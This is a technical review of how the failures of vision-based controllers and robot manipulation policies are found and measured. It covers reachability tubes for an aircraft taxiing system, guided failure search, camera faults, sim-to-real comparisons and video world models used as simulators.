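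For TaxiNet, the whole analysis took about 6.5 hours, while simulating a run from every grid point would take an estimated 67.5 days. The paper gives the number of runs as about 10^5, but at 6 seconds each, these would take only seven days. The 67.5-day estimate is consistent with about a million runs, which is also roughly the number of grid points. For the indoor robot, the analysis took 6.5 days, six of them for rendering images and running the network. Chakraborty and Bansal estimate that the separate runs would take about 11,000 days, or 30 years, based on the average time for ten of them.

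These comparisons make simulation look worse than it is, since few engineers would simulate a run from every grid point. A random sample of 3,000 TaxiNet runs would take five hours and estimate the share of unsafe starting states to within about two percentage points. Random search found the subtlest failure in the study, a confusing runway marking, once every 145 runs on average, or about every 15 minutes of computing. But a list of failed runs doesn't show where the safe region ends, and someone would still have to notice that a few of the failures had a common cause. In the tube, those failures formed a bulge at one point along the runway.

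### What the tubes showed

To find out which failures came from the camera and network, Chakraborty and Bansal computed a second tube for an aircraft whose estimates are always exact. If a state is only in the first tube, a run from that state fails because of the vision system and would otherwise have been safe.

Many of these states were near the runway's edges with the nose pointing outward. There the camera captures little of the runway, and the network misestimates the aircraft's position where the aircraft has the least room to recover. The tube was also larger on the right of the centreline than on the left, because the camera is on the right wing and has more of the runway in view when the aircraft is on the left.

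The bulge appeared 110 m along the runway. When the aircraft started from one of the states in the bulge, the network misidentified a marking at the side of the runway as the centreline, and the aircraft followed it off the edge. Chakraborty and Bansal then covered the marking in the images with a patch in the runway's colour, and the aircraft taxied safely from the same state. This is strong evidence that the marking caused the failure, because nothing else had changed.

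At nine in the evening, the aircraft also taxied safely from that state because the marking was too dark to see. When the researchers brightened only the marking in the night image, the position error grew. Darkness caused failures elsewhere. At 190 m, an aircraft that started near the left edge ran off the runway at night because the centreline was too dim, but stayed on it in the morning. Testing only at night, on the assumption that night is harder than day, would have missed the problem with the marking.

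The indoor robot drives through scanned office buildings from the Stanford Building Parser Dataset. Its network receives a 224-by-224-pixel image, the robot's speed and turn rate, and a goal. The network returns a nearby point to drive to, and a conventional planner computes the path. The researchers computed the states from which the robot reaches the goal without a collision and counted all others as unsafe.

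The robot sometimes hit table corners and chair legs when it started close to them, because it didn't turn away sharply enough. When it started further back, it could see more of the free floor and reached the goal. It also tried to drive through gaps between furniture that were too narrow for its 20 cm radius. Chakraborty and Bansal suggest that a depth estimate might help, because a single colour image shows the opening but not its exact width.

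Other collisions involved surfaces that the network seemed to treat as open space. The robot drove into a glass door with a low wooden frame, where the camera could see the floor through the glass. In one hallway, the network repeatedly chose a point inside a wall. When the researchers recoloured that wall to match another, the network chose a point near the floor instead. An engineer with only a floor plan would have had no reason to suspect that wall more than the others.

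### Why the tube is not a proof

The simulator gives no bound on the controller's actions between grid points. TaxiNet's grid points are 1.5 m apart along the runway, so if the network misread images only along a 50 cm strip of runway, the strip could fall between two rows of points and the tests would miss the error.

When the tube predicts that a state leads to failure, an engineer can check the prediction by simulating a run from that state, as Chakraborty and Bansal did for their examples. There is no equally simple check for states outside the tube, because one successful run shows only that that run was safe. The method is therefore more reliable for finding failures than for certifying that there are none. Each tube also covers only one fixed scene, such as one runway at one time of day.

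### Changing conditions and a fallback

Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, added the time of day and the cloud cover to the analysis. To avoid a larger grid, they used a neural network that takes the state, these conditions and the time and returns the value function. They trained the network to approximately satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi equation at about a million sampled points. The result is another approximation, with the network's own errors added.

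The new method saved only a little time, taking about 15 hours when a grid would have taken about 19, though the difference should grow with more variables. The researchers also had to train a separate network for each of five runways, because training one network for all of them was unstable.

Cloud cover made little difference to TaxiNet. The controller averages and shrinks each image before the network processes it, which removes most of the difference in colour between clear and overcast skies. The aircraft's own shadow, visible in the evening, also had little effect.

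The researchers used the tubes to train a failure detector, a second network that labels each camera image as safe or dangerous. An image counts as dangerous if the aircraft's state lies in the tube, so nobody has to label images by hand. The labels also account for the whole closed loop. When the researchers instead labelled images by the size of the estimation error, they marked as dangerous some states from which the aircraft recovered easily and missed others where a small error took it off the runway. An ensemble of five TaxiNet networks, whose disagreement was meant to signal danger, did no better, and in some dangerous states all five agreed on the wrong answer.

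The detector was trained on 240,000 morning and night images of three runways. The test images showed those runways and two new ones in the evening. Conformal prediction set the detector's threshold so that it should catch at least 99.5% of dangerous images if new images resemble the calibration images. It caught 99.2% of the dangerous images across the whole test set, and between 98% and 99% at Newark, one of the new airports. At San Francisco, the other new airport, it caught 99.9% but mislabelled nearly 30% of all images, almost always as false alarms. The detector did worst near the edge of the tube, where almost identical images can lead to different outcomes, and on yellow lines, which the training runways lacked.

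Each alarm triggers a fallback that slows the aircraft by 0.01 m/s. With the fallback, the unsafe share of the states fell from 25.75% to 14.83%, a 42% reduction. That figure may overstate the benefit. The system handles 25 images a second, so stopping from 5 m/s takes 500 alarms in a row, or 20 seconds, but the tubes cover only 10 seconds. If the tube with the fallback has the same time limit, some aircraft counted as safe may still have been rolling toward the edge when the calculation ended.

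### Searching for failures in robot manipulation

Researchers test vision-language-action models by running them on many simulated scenes. Most benchmarks use a fixed or random set of scenes, but *FATE-VLA* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) uses a guided search to choose them.

The robot's task is to pick up one of seven objects, such as an apple or a sponge. A scene consists of the object, its position on the table and its orientation. After each run, the method trains a failure predictor on all the results so far. It then proposes a set of new scenes, many of them near earlier failures, and scores each one as

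α · (predicted probability of failure) + (1 − α) · (distance to the nearest tested scene).

The distance ranges from 0 to 1. The weight α grows with every run, up to 0.85, so the search explores widely at first and later concentrates on likely failures. A variant sorts the candidates by distance and runs the first one predicted to fail. If none is predicted to fail, it runs the most distant one.

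Kanwal and colleagues compared these methods with random scenes and with a search that only spreads its scenes out. They repeated each search ten times, with 200 runs each time. The table gives the percentage of runs that failed.

| Model | Random scenes | Spread-out scenes | Best guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.6 | 35.6 | 36.5 | 65.3 |
| EO-1 | 36.7 | 38.0 | 60.0 |
| π0 | 54.0 | 55.5 | 73.7 |
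| OpenVLA | 95.3 | 95.7 | 97.5 |

Spreading the scenes out barely helped, so nearly all of the gain came from the failure predictor. Failures evidently cluster in regions that a simple predictor can learn within 200 runs. OpenVLA fails in almost every scene, so guiding the search doesn't help.

Kanwal and colleagues write that GR00T N1.6's success rate "dropped from 64.4% to 34.7%". Only the choice of scenes changed. The 64.4% estimates how often the model succeeds on random scenes of this kind, while the 34.7% measures how well the guided search finds scenes where it fails. The guided search is more useful to a developer who wants examples for retraining, but a buyer comparing two robots needs the random sample or the same fixed set of scenes for both.

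### How much a success rate depends on the scenes

In *RoboLab*, Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) built 120 household tasks in which a robot arm has to pick up objects and put them somewhere. They tested models that had learned from recordings of physical robots and had never seen the simulator's scenes. The best one, π0.5, completed 28.0% of its runs, and GR00T N1.6 completed 7.2%. The version that Kanwal and colleagues tested had picked up its object in 64.4% of random scenes. These results are compatible, because the two versions had different training and the tasks differed in difficulty, but they show that a success rate means little without a description of the scenes.

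The wording of the instructions also made a large difference. Vague instructions lowered π0.5's success rate from 28.0% to 15.3%, even though the scenes and goals were the same.

To find out which conditions matter, Yang and colleagues randomly varied the scene in two simple tasks and estimated which parameter values were typical of successful runs. In nearly all of these runs, the wrist camera, mounted near the gripper, was close to its usual position. π0.5 succeeded in 60% of runs with the wrist camera repositioned, compared with 85% with the external camera repositioned. Moving the objects by up to 20 cm had little effect on π0.5, but moving them by up to 30 cm lowered its success rate from 95% to 62.5%. It succeeded in at least 90% of the runs with unusual lighting. The older π0 failed every run with strong shadows, so a finding about one model may not hold for another.

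Each model had only ten runs per task. As Yang and colleagues point out, this makes a success rate of about 50% on a single task uncertain by about 30 percentage points either way. Even ten successes in ten runs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 26%. The average over all 120 tasks is much more precise.

### Changing the scene during a run

Most benchmarks set the conditions before the robot starts to move. In a closed loop, the same change can have a different effect halfway through a task, because the robot is already committed to a movement. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 8,000 pairs of runs for each of 14 models. Both runs in a pair have the same task, starting state and random seed, and the robot makes the same movements until its gripper approaches the object. Then one run continues unchanged, while in the other the target or its destination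 moves, the camera shifts, the lighting changes, or one of four other events occurs.

Every model's success rate fell with the event, by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. The best model, MolmoAct2, fell from 80.3% to 66.9%. SmolVLA lost the fewest points, from 26.1% to 15.0%, but only because it had few successes to lose. The event turned 56.1% of them into failures, compared with 20.8% for MolmoAct2. Moving the target was the most harmful event for 11 of the 14 models. Changes to lighting or surface appearance usually did less harm, but there were extreme exceptions, such as sensor noise, which reduced Fast-WAM's success rate from 43.4% to 0.3%.

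The pairs isolate the effect of the event more precisely than two separate random samples would. They also show changes in both directions, which partly cancel out in an average. With the event, MolmoAct2 failed in 1,336 cases that it would otherwise have completed, but completed 264 that it would otherwise have failed.

Zhang and colleagues then compared a camera shift during the run with the same shift before it began. The table shows the percentage of successful runs for three models.

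| Model | No shift | Shifted during the run | Shifted from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 68.2 | 12.4 | 1.3 |
| π0.5 | 79.5 | 55.3 | 51.3 |
| HiMem-WAM | 72.5 | 72.6 | 68.8 |

All three models did better when the camera shifted late, because they had already approached the object with a familiar view. Most of the harm to X-VLA and π0.5 therefore came from the new viewpoint rather than from the change happening mid-run. But in 84 cases, a model succeeded when the camera was shifted from the start and failed only when it shifted during the run. A benchmark that fixes the conditions in advance would miss these failures.

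Delay is one possible explanation for the losses. These models usually plan several movements from one image, so the robot carries out a few outdated movements before it reacts. Zhang and colleagues varied how many movements four models made per image, on a smaller set of 800 pairs. At every setting, success with the event stayed 11.1 to 23.0 percentage points below success without it. X-VLA even did better with less frequent images. With the event, its success rate was 10.8% when it took a new image every two movements and 39.2% when it took one every 16. Taking images more often is therefore not enough if the model can't use the information in them.

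### Black images and frozen images

A camera can also fail outright. It may go black, or a broken connection may leave the controller with an old image. Suh, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Blackout vs. Freeze*, tested both faults on π0.5 and GR00T models with a scene camera and a wrist camera. They recorded the robot's physical behavior as well as whether it completed the task. The table gives percentages of runs, with the wrist camera either working normally or failing from the start. "High force" means a contact force above 100 newtons for at least five consecutive time steps, and "overspeed" means a joint exceeded its speed limit.

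| Model | Wrist camera | Task completed | High force | Overspeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | normal | 95.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| π0.5 | black | 21.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| π0.5 | frozen | 0.0 | 36.0 | 38.0 |
| GR00T | normal | 99.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GR00T | black | 8.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| GR00T | frozen | 0.0 | 28.0 | 82.0 |

GR00T's task completion is similarly poor with a black or a frozen camera image, but a robot with a frozen image often pushes hard against things and moves too fast, while one with a black image mostly fails without doing much damage. With a frozen wrist image, π0.5 displaced other objects by more than 2 cm in 42.7% of runs, compared with 5.3% for a black one.

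The closed loop explains at least part of this. A frozen image looks valid, so the controller keeps correcting an error that it may already have removed. If TaxiNet's image froze when the aircraft was 2 m from the centreline and parallel to it, the aircraft would keep turning at about 1.5 degrees a second, cross the line and leave the runway on the other side after about 14 seconds. Similarly, the robot arms' movements closely matched those with a working camera for the first 20 time steps, but no longer pointed in the same direction after 50.

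Suh and colleagues also report that a black wrist image causes more dropped objects than a frozen one if the fault begins after the gripper has closed, but the evidence is weak. In 150 runs per condition, π0.5 dropped the object six times with a black image (4.0%) and three times with a frozen one (2.0%), while GR00T dropped it ten times (6.7%) and six times (4.0%). These differences could easily be due to chance. Leaving out proprioception, the robot's measurement of its own joint positions, had a much larger effect. In models trained without it, a black wrist image led to drops in 28.7% of runs for π0.5 and 42.7% for GR00T.

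### Sorting the failures

A stress test can produce thousands of failed runs, and someone has to work out what they have in common. Chakraborty and Bansal did this by hand, looking at the images from suspicious parts of the tube. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) automates it with general-purpose AI models.

The program first selects video frames around the failure that differ noticeably. A model that processes both images and text then describes what happened and suggests a cause. A language model sorts these explanations into groups, repeats the sorting with several differently worded prompts, and merges the results into one list of failure types. Finally, it assigns each run to the types that fit. Sorting by explanation instead of by image helps separate different failures in similar-looking scenes, such as dropping a pot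 in one kitchen and choosing the wrong tool in another.

The researchers tested this on RoboFail, a collection of failed kitchen tasks for which experts have recorded the causes. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model they tried, agreed with the experts' explanations in 76% of the simulated failures and 57% of those on a physical robot. A language model judged the agreement, so these figures have some error. At this level of accuracy, the groups can help a developer decide which failures to examine first, but the suggested cause of any single failure may well be wrong.

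An engineer can test a suggested cause of a failure by removing it from the simulated scene and repeating the run, as Chakraborty and Bansal did when they covered the runway marking. A recording from a physical robot doesn't allow this unless someone first rebuilds the scene in a simulator.

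## What a simulated result shows about the real robot

TaxiNet followed a misleading runway marking in images from the flight simulator X-Plane, and Chakraborty and colleagues say their method assumes access to a simulator. A physical aircraft might not follow the same marking, because a controller can behave differently in simulation than on the physical robot. This difference is called the sim-to-real gap.

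### Three premises behind the inference

Suppose a robot succeeds in 80% of its simulated runs. An engineer who concludes that the physical robot will also succeed about 80% of the time relies on three premises:

1. The simulated images match real ones in the features that the controller responds to.
2. The simulated robot and the objects around it move enough like the real ones.
3. The simulated scenes include the situations that matter, in roughly the right proportions.

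The first premise doesn't require images that look real to a person. TaxiNet averages and shrinks each image, so fine texture hardly affects it. Another network's output may change because of a missing shadow that nobody would notice.

Each premise can fail in two directions. The simulator may produce failures that would never happen in reality, or it may miss real ones. Here are some hypothetical examples for TaxiNet:

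| Premise | Failure only in simulation | Real failure that simulation misses |
|---|---|---|
| Images | The simulator draws the centreline too faintly at dusk, and the network loses it | Sun on a scratched lens hides the centreline, but the simulated lens has no scratches |
| Physics | The simulated tyres slip more than real ones | The real nose wheel turns late, and the aircraft overshoots the line |
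| Scenes | The tests combine a low sun with midnight runway lighting | A repair crew has left a strip of fresh asphalt that no test scene contains |

A simulator can also give the right success rate by accident. If its images are too easy to interpret and its objects are too slippery, the two errors may cancel on one task. On a task where grip matters less, the simulated success rate would then be too high.

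### Separating the images from the physics

*PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang et al., 2025) tested the first two premises separately on a robot arm by simulating only part of each run. The arm's controller was π0-FAST, a vision-language-action model.

In one experiment, the model received real images, but the arm moved to joint positions that a physics simulator had computed, and performance didn't drop. In the other, the model received simulated images while the real arm carried out the model's actions and the simulator copied the arm's joint positions. Performance fell by about 25% across three tasks.

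This suggests that the images cause more trouble than the physics, but neither experiment isolates the effect of contact with objects. In the first, the gripper touched real objects, so simulated friction had no effect. In the second, the objects that counted towards success existed only in the simulator, so simulated contact may have caused some of the drop.

Jain and colleagues reduce the gap by training the models for another 1,000 steps on a mixture of 90% real and 10% simulated data. The simulated data is about 350 demonstrations in 15 scenes that don't appear in the tests. Without this step, the simulated scores were too weakly related to the real ones to rank the models accurately. But the step also changes the controller under test. It could make the model less sensitive to lighting in general, in which case simulated tests would miss a weakness of the original model.

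### The same cases on a test track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues ran the same driving cases in a simulator and on a test track in California. In each case, a self-driving car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. The cases differ in three ways: how long the pedestrian waits before starting, how far they walk before hesitating and how long they pause. A run is unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian come within 2.5 m of each other.

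The simulator contained a detailed copy of the track, built from lidar scans and photographs. The researchers simulated 1,294 cases, of which 2% were unsafe, and repeated seven of them on the track with a real car and a pedestrian dummy.

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe by a wide margin | 2 | 5 | 0 |

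On the track, 62.5% of the runs that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe, and 93.3% of those that were safe in simulation were also safe. In one of the unsafe track runs, the car hit a dummy.

Simulation was useful for choosing what to test. Eight people took half a day to set up the track and another half day to complete about 25 runs. If 2% of cases were unsafe on the track too, 25 randomly chosen runs would have had only a 40% chance of including an unsafe one.

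The two percentages are much less certain. Even if the runs were independent, the 95% intervals would be 24% to 91% for the unsafe verdicts and 68% to almost 100% for the safe ones. The researchers also picked the cases by hand, so the percentages don't estimate how often this simulator's verdicts hold in general.

Some of the disagreement came from variation between track runs. In five track runs of one case, the smallest distance between car and dummy ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 m, compared with 4.8 m in simulation. One likely reason is that a person started the dummy by hand at the end of a countdown. To allow for such differences, Fremont and colleagues measured what the car and dummy had done in four track runs and simulated each of these runs five more times.

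Fremont and colleagues compared the paths using the Skorokhod distance, which measures the worst deviation between two runs in space or time and counts a metre the same as a second. The average distance was 5.1 to 10.9 between a track run and its simulations, and 1.1 to 3.7 among repeated simulations of one run. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator didn't fully model the slope of the road. They conclude that their simulator reproduces the general course of a run but isn't accurate enough to transfer guarantees to the real car.

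We also learn little about camera images from the study, because the car's software detected obstacles with lidar. The software failed to detect the dummy for at least a second before the collision. The researchers blame the planning software for four of the other five unsafe runs, because it kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and driving on.

### Ranking policies for robot arms

Recent studies of robot arms mostly test whether a simulator ranks several controllers, called policies, in the right order. They report the Pearson correlation r, which is 1 if simulated and real scores lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relation.

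Jain and colleagues used videos a few minutes long to copy six real scenes into a simulator. They used Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a large number of small coloured discs that a computer can draw from any viewpoint. In each scene, every policy ran 20 times on the real robot and 50 times in simulation, and received a score for how much of the task it completed. The correlation between the real and simulated scores averaged 0.9 over the six scenes, and the lowest was 0.81.

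Each correlation is based on only a handful of policies. With five policies, r = 0.9 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 0.99, by the usual approximation. Agreement across six scenes makes the overall result more convincing, although all six use the same policies.

Even a perfect correlation doesn't mean that simulated and real success rates match. If three policies succeed in 40%, 60% and 80% of real runs and in 70%, 80% and 90% of simulated ones, r is 1. A developer could rely on this simulator to choose the best policy, but its failure rates are half the real ones.

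*Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) reports such differences for tasks like packing a soft toy and routing a rope. For one toy-packing policy, real and simulated success rates both peaked after 5,000 training iterations and had fallen significantly by 7,000. For other policies, the simulator reproduced the trend but not the success rates. Each policy version was run only 16 to 27 times, and with 20 runs, a success rate near 50% is uncertain by about 22 percentage points either way.

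Some simulated results don't even show which policies are better. Jain and colleagues also trained their policies on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks, and tested them on the same tasks. Nearly all scored between 90% and 95%, although their real-world performance ranged from poor to good. RoboLab avoids this problem by testing policies that weren't trained in its simulator, and Yang and colleagues report that its results correlate with those of a real-world benchmark. But they compare whole benchmarks, which is weaker evidence than comparing results on the same cases in simulation and on the real robot.

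### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

An engineer can measure a simulator's error and correct for it. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) does this with prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that combines many predictions with a few reliable measurements. Astronomers, for example, can use it to combine a computer's classifications of many galaxies with human labels for a few.

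For a robot, the engineer draws some situations at random and runs each one both in reality and in simulation. These are the pairs. The engineer also simulates many further situations from the same distribution. The estimate of real success is

estimate = average simulated result + average of (real result − simulated result) over the pairs.

Suppose 1,000 simulated runs succeed 80% of the time. In 50 pairs of simulated and real runs, the simulated robot succeeds 40 times and the real one 35 times, so the real success rate is 10 percentage points lower. The estimated real success rate is then 80% − 10% = 70%.

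The uncertainty has two parts. A success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, so the variance of a single simulated result is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The variance of the average of 1,000 results is 0.16/1,000 = 0.00016.

Each pair's difference is −1 if only the simulated robot succeeded, +1 if only the real one did, and 0 if both had the same result. If seven of the 50 pairs have a difference of −1 and two have +1, the average is −0.1, as required. The variance of a single difference is 9/50 − 0.1² = 0.17, and the variance of the average of 50 differences is 0.17/50 = 0.0034.

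The pairs therefore contribute about 21 times as much variance as the 1,000 simulated runs. The total variance is 0.00356, and the standard error is its square root, 0.060. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 58% to 82%. A million simulated runs would narrow it only slightly, from 11.7 percentage points either way to 11.4.

How much the simulator helps depends on whether it fails in the same situations as the real robot. In all three rows below, simulation succeeds in 40 of the 50 pairs and the real robot in 35, so the estimate is always 70%.

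| Only simulation succeeded | Only the real robot succeeded | Correlation within pairs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 pairs | 0 pairs | 0.76 | 61% to 79% |
| 7 pairs | 2 pairs | 0.55 | 58% to 82% |
| 12 pairs | 7 pairs | 0 | 53% to 87% |

The 50 real runs alone would give an interval from 57% to 83%, so adding a simulator whose failures are unrelated to the real robot's makes the estimate less precise. With unlimited simulation, the interval shrinks only if the correlation between paired simulated and real results exceeds σ_sim/(2σ_real), where σ_sim and σ_real are the standard deviations of single simulated and real results. Here the threshold is 0.40/(2 × 0.46), or about 0.44.

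This correlation is across individual situations for one policy, whereas Jain and colleagues correlate the average scores of different policies. A simulator can rank policies perfectly and still be poor at predicting which objects a given policy will drop.

Badithela and colleagues measured the benefit on a robot arm that picks up objects, most of them toy kitchen items. With 60 pairs and 700 further simulations, the correlation for one policy was 0.72, and the 90% interval shrank from 18.7 to 16 percentage points. The method needed over 25% fewer real trials to reach that interval than real trials alone would have. For a second policy, π0, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was over 20%. When they left out the hardest of four starting positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05, and simulation no longer helped.

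The researchers had already tried to raise these correlations by adjusting the simulated lighting until the policy did as well as possible and averaging each simulated result over many slightly different starting positions. They also used a method that remains valid for small samples, whereas the 1.96 rule above is only approximate with 50 pairs.

The guarantee holds only if the pairs are a random sample from the conditions of interest. If an engineer runs all 50 pairs in a bright laboratory, the interval applies only to those conditions, even if the engineer adds a thousand simulated night scenes. Choosing cases because they look dangerous, as on the test track, would also bias the estimate. Badithela and colleagues met the requirement only approximately. They had about 120 real objects, so they took the objects for the further simulations from an online collection and removed those whose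 type or shape had no counterpart among the real ones.

The correction helps very little when failures are rare. Suppose a million simulated runs and all 50 pairs succeed. By the 3/n rule, the pairs rule out only real failure rates above about 6%. The simulated runs can't lower that limit unless the engineer assumes the simulator would have reproduced any real failure.

### Video models as simulators

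A video world model is a neural network that takes camera images and a robot's planned actions and generates the images that would follow. The robot's policy reacts to the generated images, and its next actions go back into the network. The network has learned from recordings how things look and move, so nobody has to build the scene or write down how cloth folds. The same network therefore has to satisfy both the first and second premises.

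Google DeepMind has tested its own robot policies in a video model. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, adapted the company's Veo 2 model to a two-armed robot with four cameras. They compared eight versions of a policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The model ranked the versions accurately, but it predicted lower success rates than the real robot achieved.

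They then used an image editor to add unfamiliar objects to the scenes or change the background, and rebuilt the edited scenes with physical objects. For the best policy, predicted and real success had a correlation of 0.86 across the kinds of change. The model correctly predicted that an unfamiliar object to pick up would reduce success the most and an extra soft toy on the table the least. The study included more than 1,600 real trials, many more than the other comparisons, but each generated run lasted only eight seconds and people had to judge the videos.

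A video model can also show accidents that would be too dangerous to stage. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it did so without removing the scissors on it. The researchers repeated both scenes with props and the real robot behaved the same way, which confirms that these two weaknesses are real. But they are selected examples, so they don't show what share of the accidents in generated videos would also happen in reality.

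The model also makes mistakes that a conventional simulator wouldn't. In one video, a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling another one. Choromanski and colleagues say contact with small objects remains difficult.

Jain and colleagues had worse results with Ctrl-World, an openly available video model. Its videos often showed made-up things when the robot touched an object, and it ranked the policies incorrectly. To measure the ranking error, they took each policy's largest real difference in score from any policy that the simulation put in the wrong order relative to it. These differences averaged 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two studies used different models, robots and scenes, so Google's results may not apply to other video models.

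### Steering a video model towards bad outcomes

The same action can have several outcomes. If a robot drops an open bag from high above a table, the contents may or may not spill, and a few randomly generated videos of the drop may all show no spill. *STRESSDREAM* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) searches for the harmful outcome.

Their video models start from a long list of random numbers, called noise, and turn it into a video step by step. For a given situation and action, the same noise always leads to the same video, so choosing the noise amounts to choosing the future. The search repeats these steps:

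1. Generate a video of the planned action.
2. Ask a model that understands images and text whether a named event, such as "the coffee beans spill", happens in it. The score is log p(yes) − log p(no), where p is the probability that the model gives to each answer.
3. Change the noise slightly in the direction that should raise the score.

Without a further restriction, the search would soon find noise unlike anything in the video model's training, and the resulting video might be nonsense. The method therefore penalises noise that doesn't look random. In the driving model, the noise is about a million numbers. If they are random, the square root of the sum of their squares is almost always within two or three of 1,000, so one part of the penalty grows as this value moves away from 1,000. Other parts penalise patterns among the numbers.

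With this search, the evaluation detected 94% of harmful outcomes, up from 54%. When the researchers used the results to prefer actions without a plausible bad outcome, a vision-language-action model's success rate rose from 39% to 71%.

The first figure measures only detection. An evaluator that called every action dangerous would detect 100% of the dangerous ones, so the number of false alarms matters too. The rise in task success suggests that the warnings were useful, because a robot that avoided most harmless actions would have trouble finishing its tasks.

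"Plausible" here means plausible according to the video model. If its training videos contain no spills from a certain kind of bag, the search may find none, however often that bag spills in reality. If the model has learned that cups sometimes pass through tables, the search may find accidents that can't happen. Like other guided searches, this one doesn't estimate how often a bad outcome occurs.

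### Checking the learned simulator

A researcher can first test such a method in a simulation with known rules. Seo and colleagues used a simple simulated car whose steering reverses at random in 20% of time steps. They could calculate which action sequences might lead to a collision, and they report that the method steered the video model towards failures only when a failure was possible. This tests the search method, but the video model had learned from 4,000 runs of one car, which is far easier to model than a kitchen or a street.

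For a physical robot, the most direct check is to compare the model's predictions with what the cameras record. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, make this comparison while the robot is running, though their aim is to detect robot failures. They train a small world model only on successful runs. At each moment, it predicts the next images and joint positions and estimates its own uncertainty. Unusually high uncertainty, or a large difference between prediction and observation, triggers an alarm.

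Conformal prediction sets the alarm threshold from the highest smoothed score in each successful run. This limits the share of new successful runs that trigger a false alarm, but it doesn't limit missed failures. Like other conformal guarantees, the limit may not hold if the surroundings change, the hardware wears or the sensors drift.

One test of the method used a simulated robot that pushes a T-shaped block into a slot. In some runs, the block's colour was changed or its friction reduced to cause failures, and the uncertainty was generally higher in those runs. Another test used recordings of two-armed robots handling cables in a data centre. Across the tests, the method detected 3.8% more failures than the next-best learned method, with about a twentieth of the trainable parameters.

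A large prediction error can mean that the robot is in trouble or that the world model is wrong. Either way, an engineer has reason to distrust simulated results for that situation. The model's uncertainty estimate is a weaker check because it can be low even when the prediction is wrong. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) points out that an uncertainty score does not depend on what actually happened, and that measuring the error against a single prediction may penalise harmless variation, such as a different but equally good path. The paper's method scores how well the observed outcome fits the range of outcomes that the model predicts.

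These checks need real observations, which are scarcest for the accidents that engineers most want to simulate. Props can replace a laptop or a pair of scissors, and a dummy can replace a pedestrian on a closed track. The paired correction would also work with a video model, because its formula doesn't depend on how the simulator produces its results. But the engineer would still have to run a random sample of the situations on the physical robot, including any sampled situation in which the simulated robot had hurt someone.
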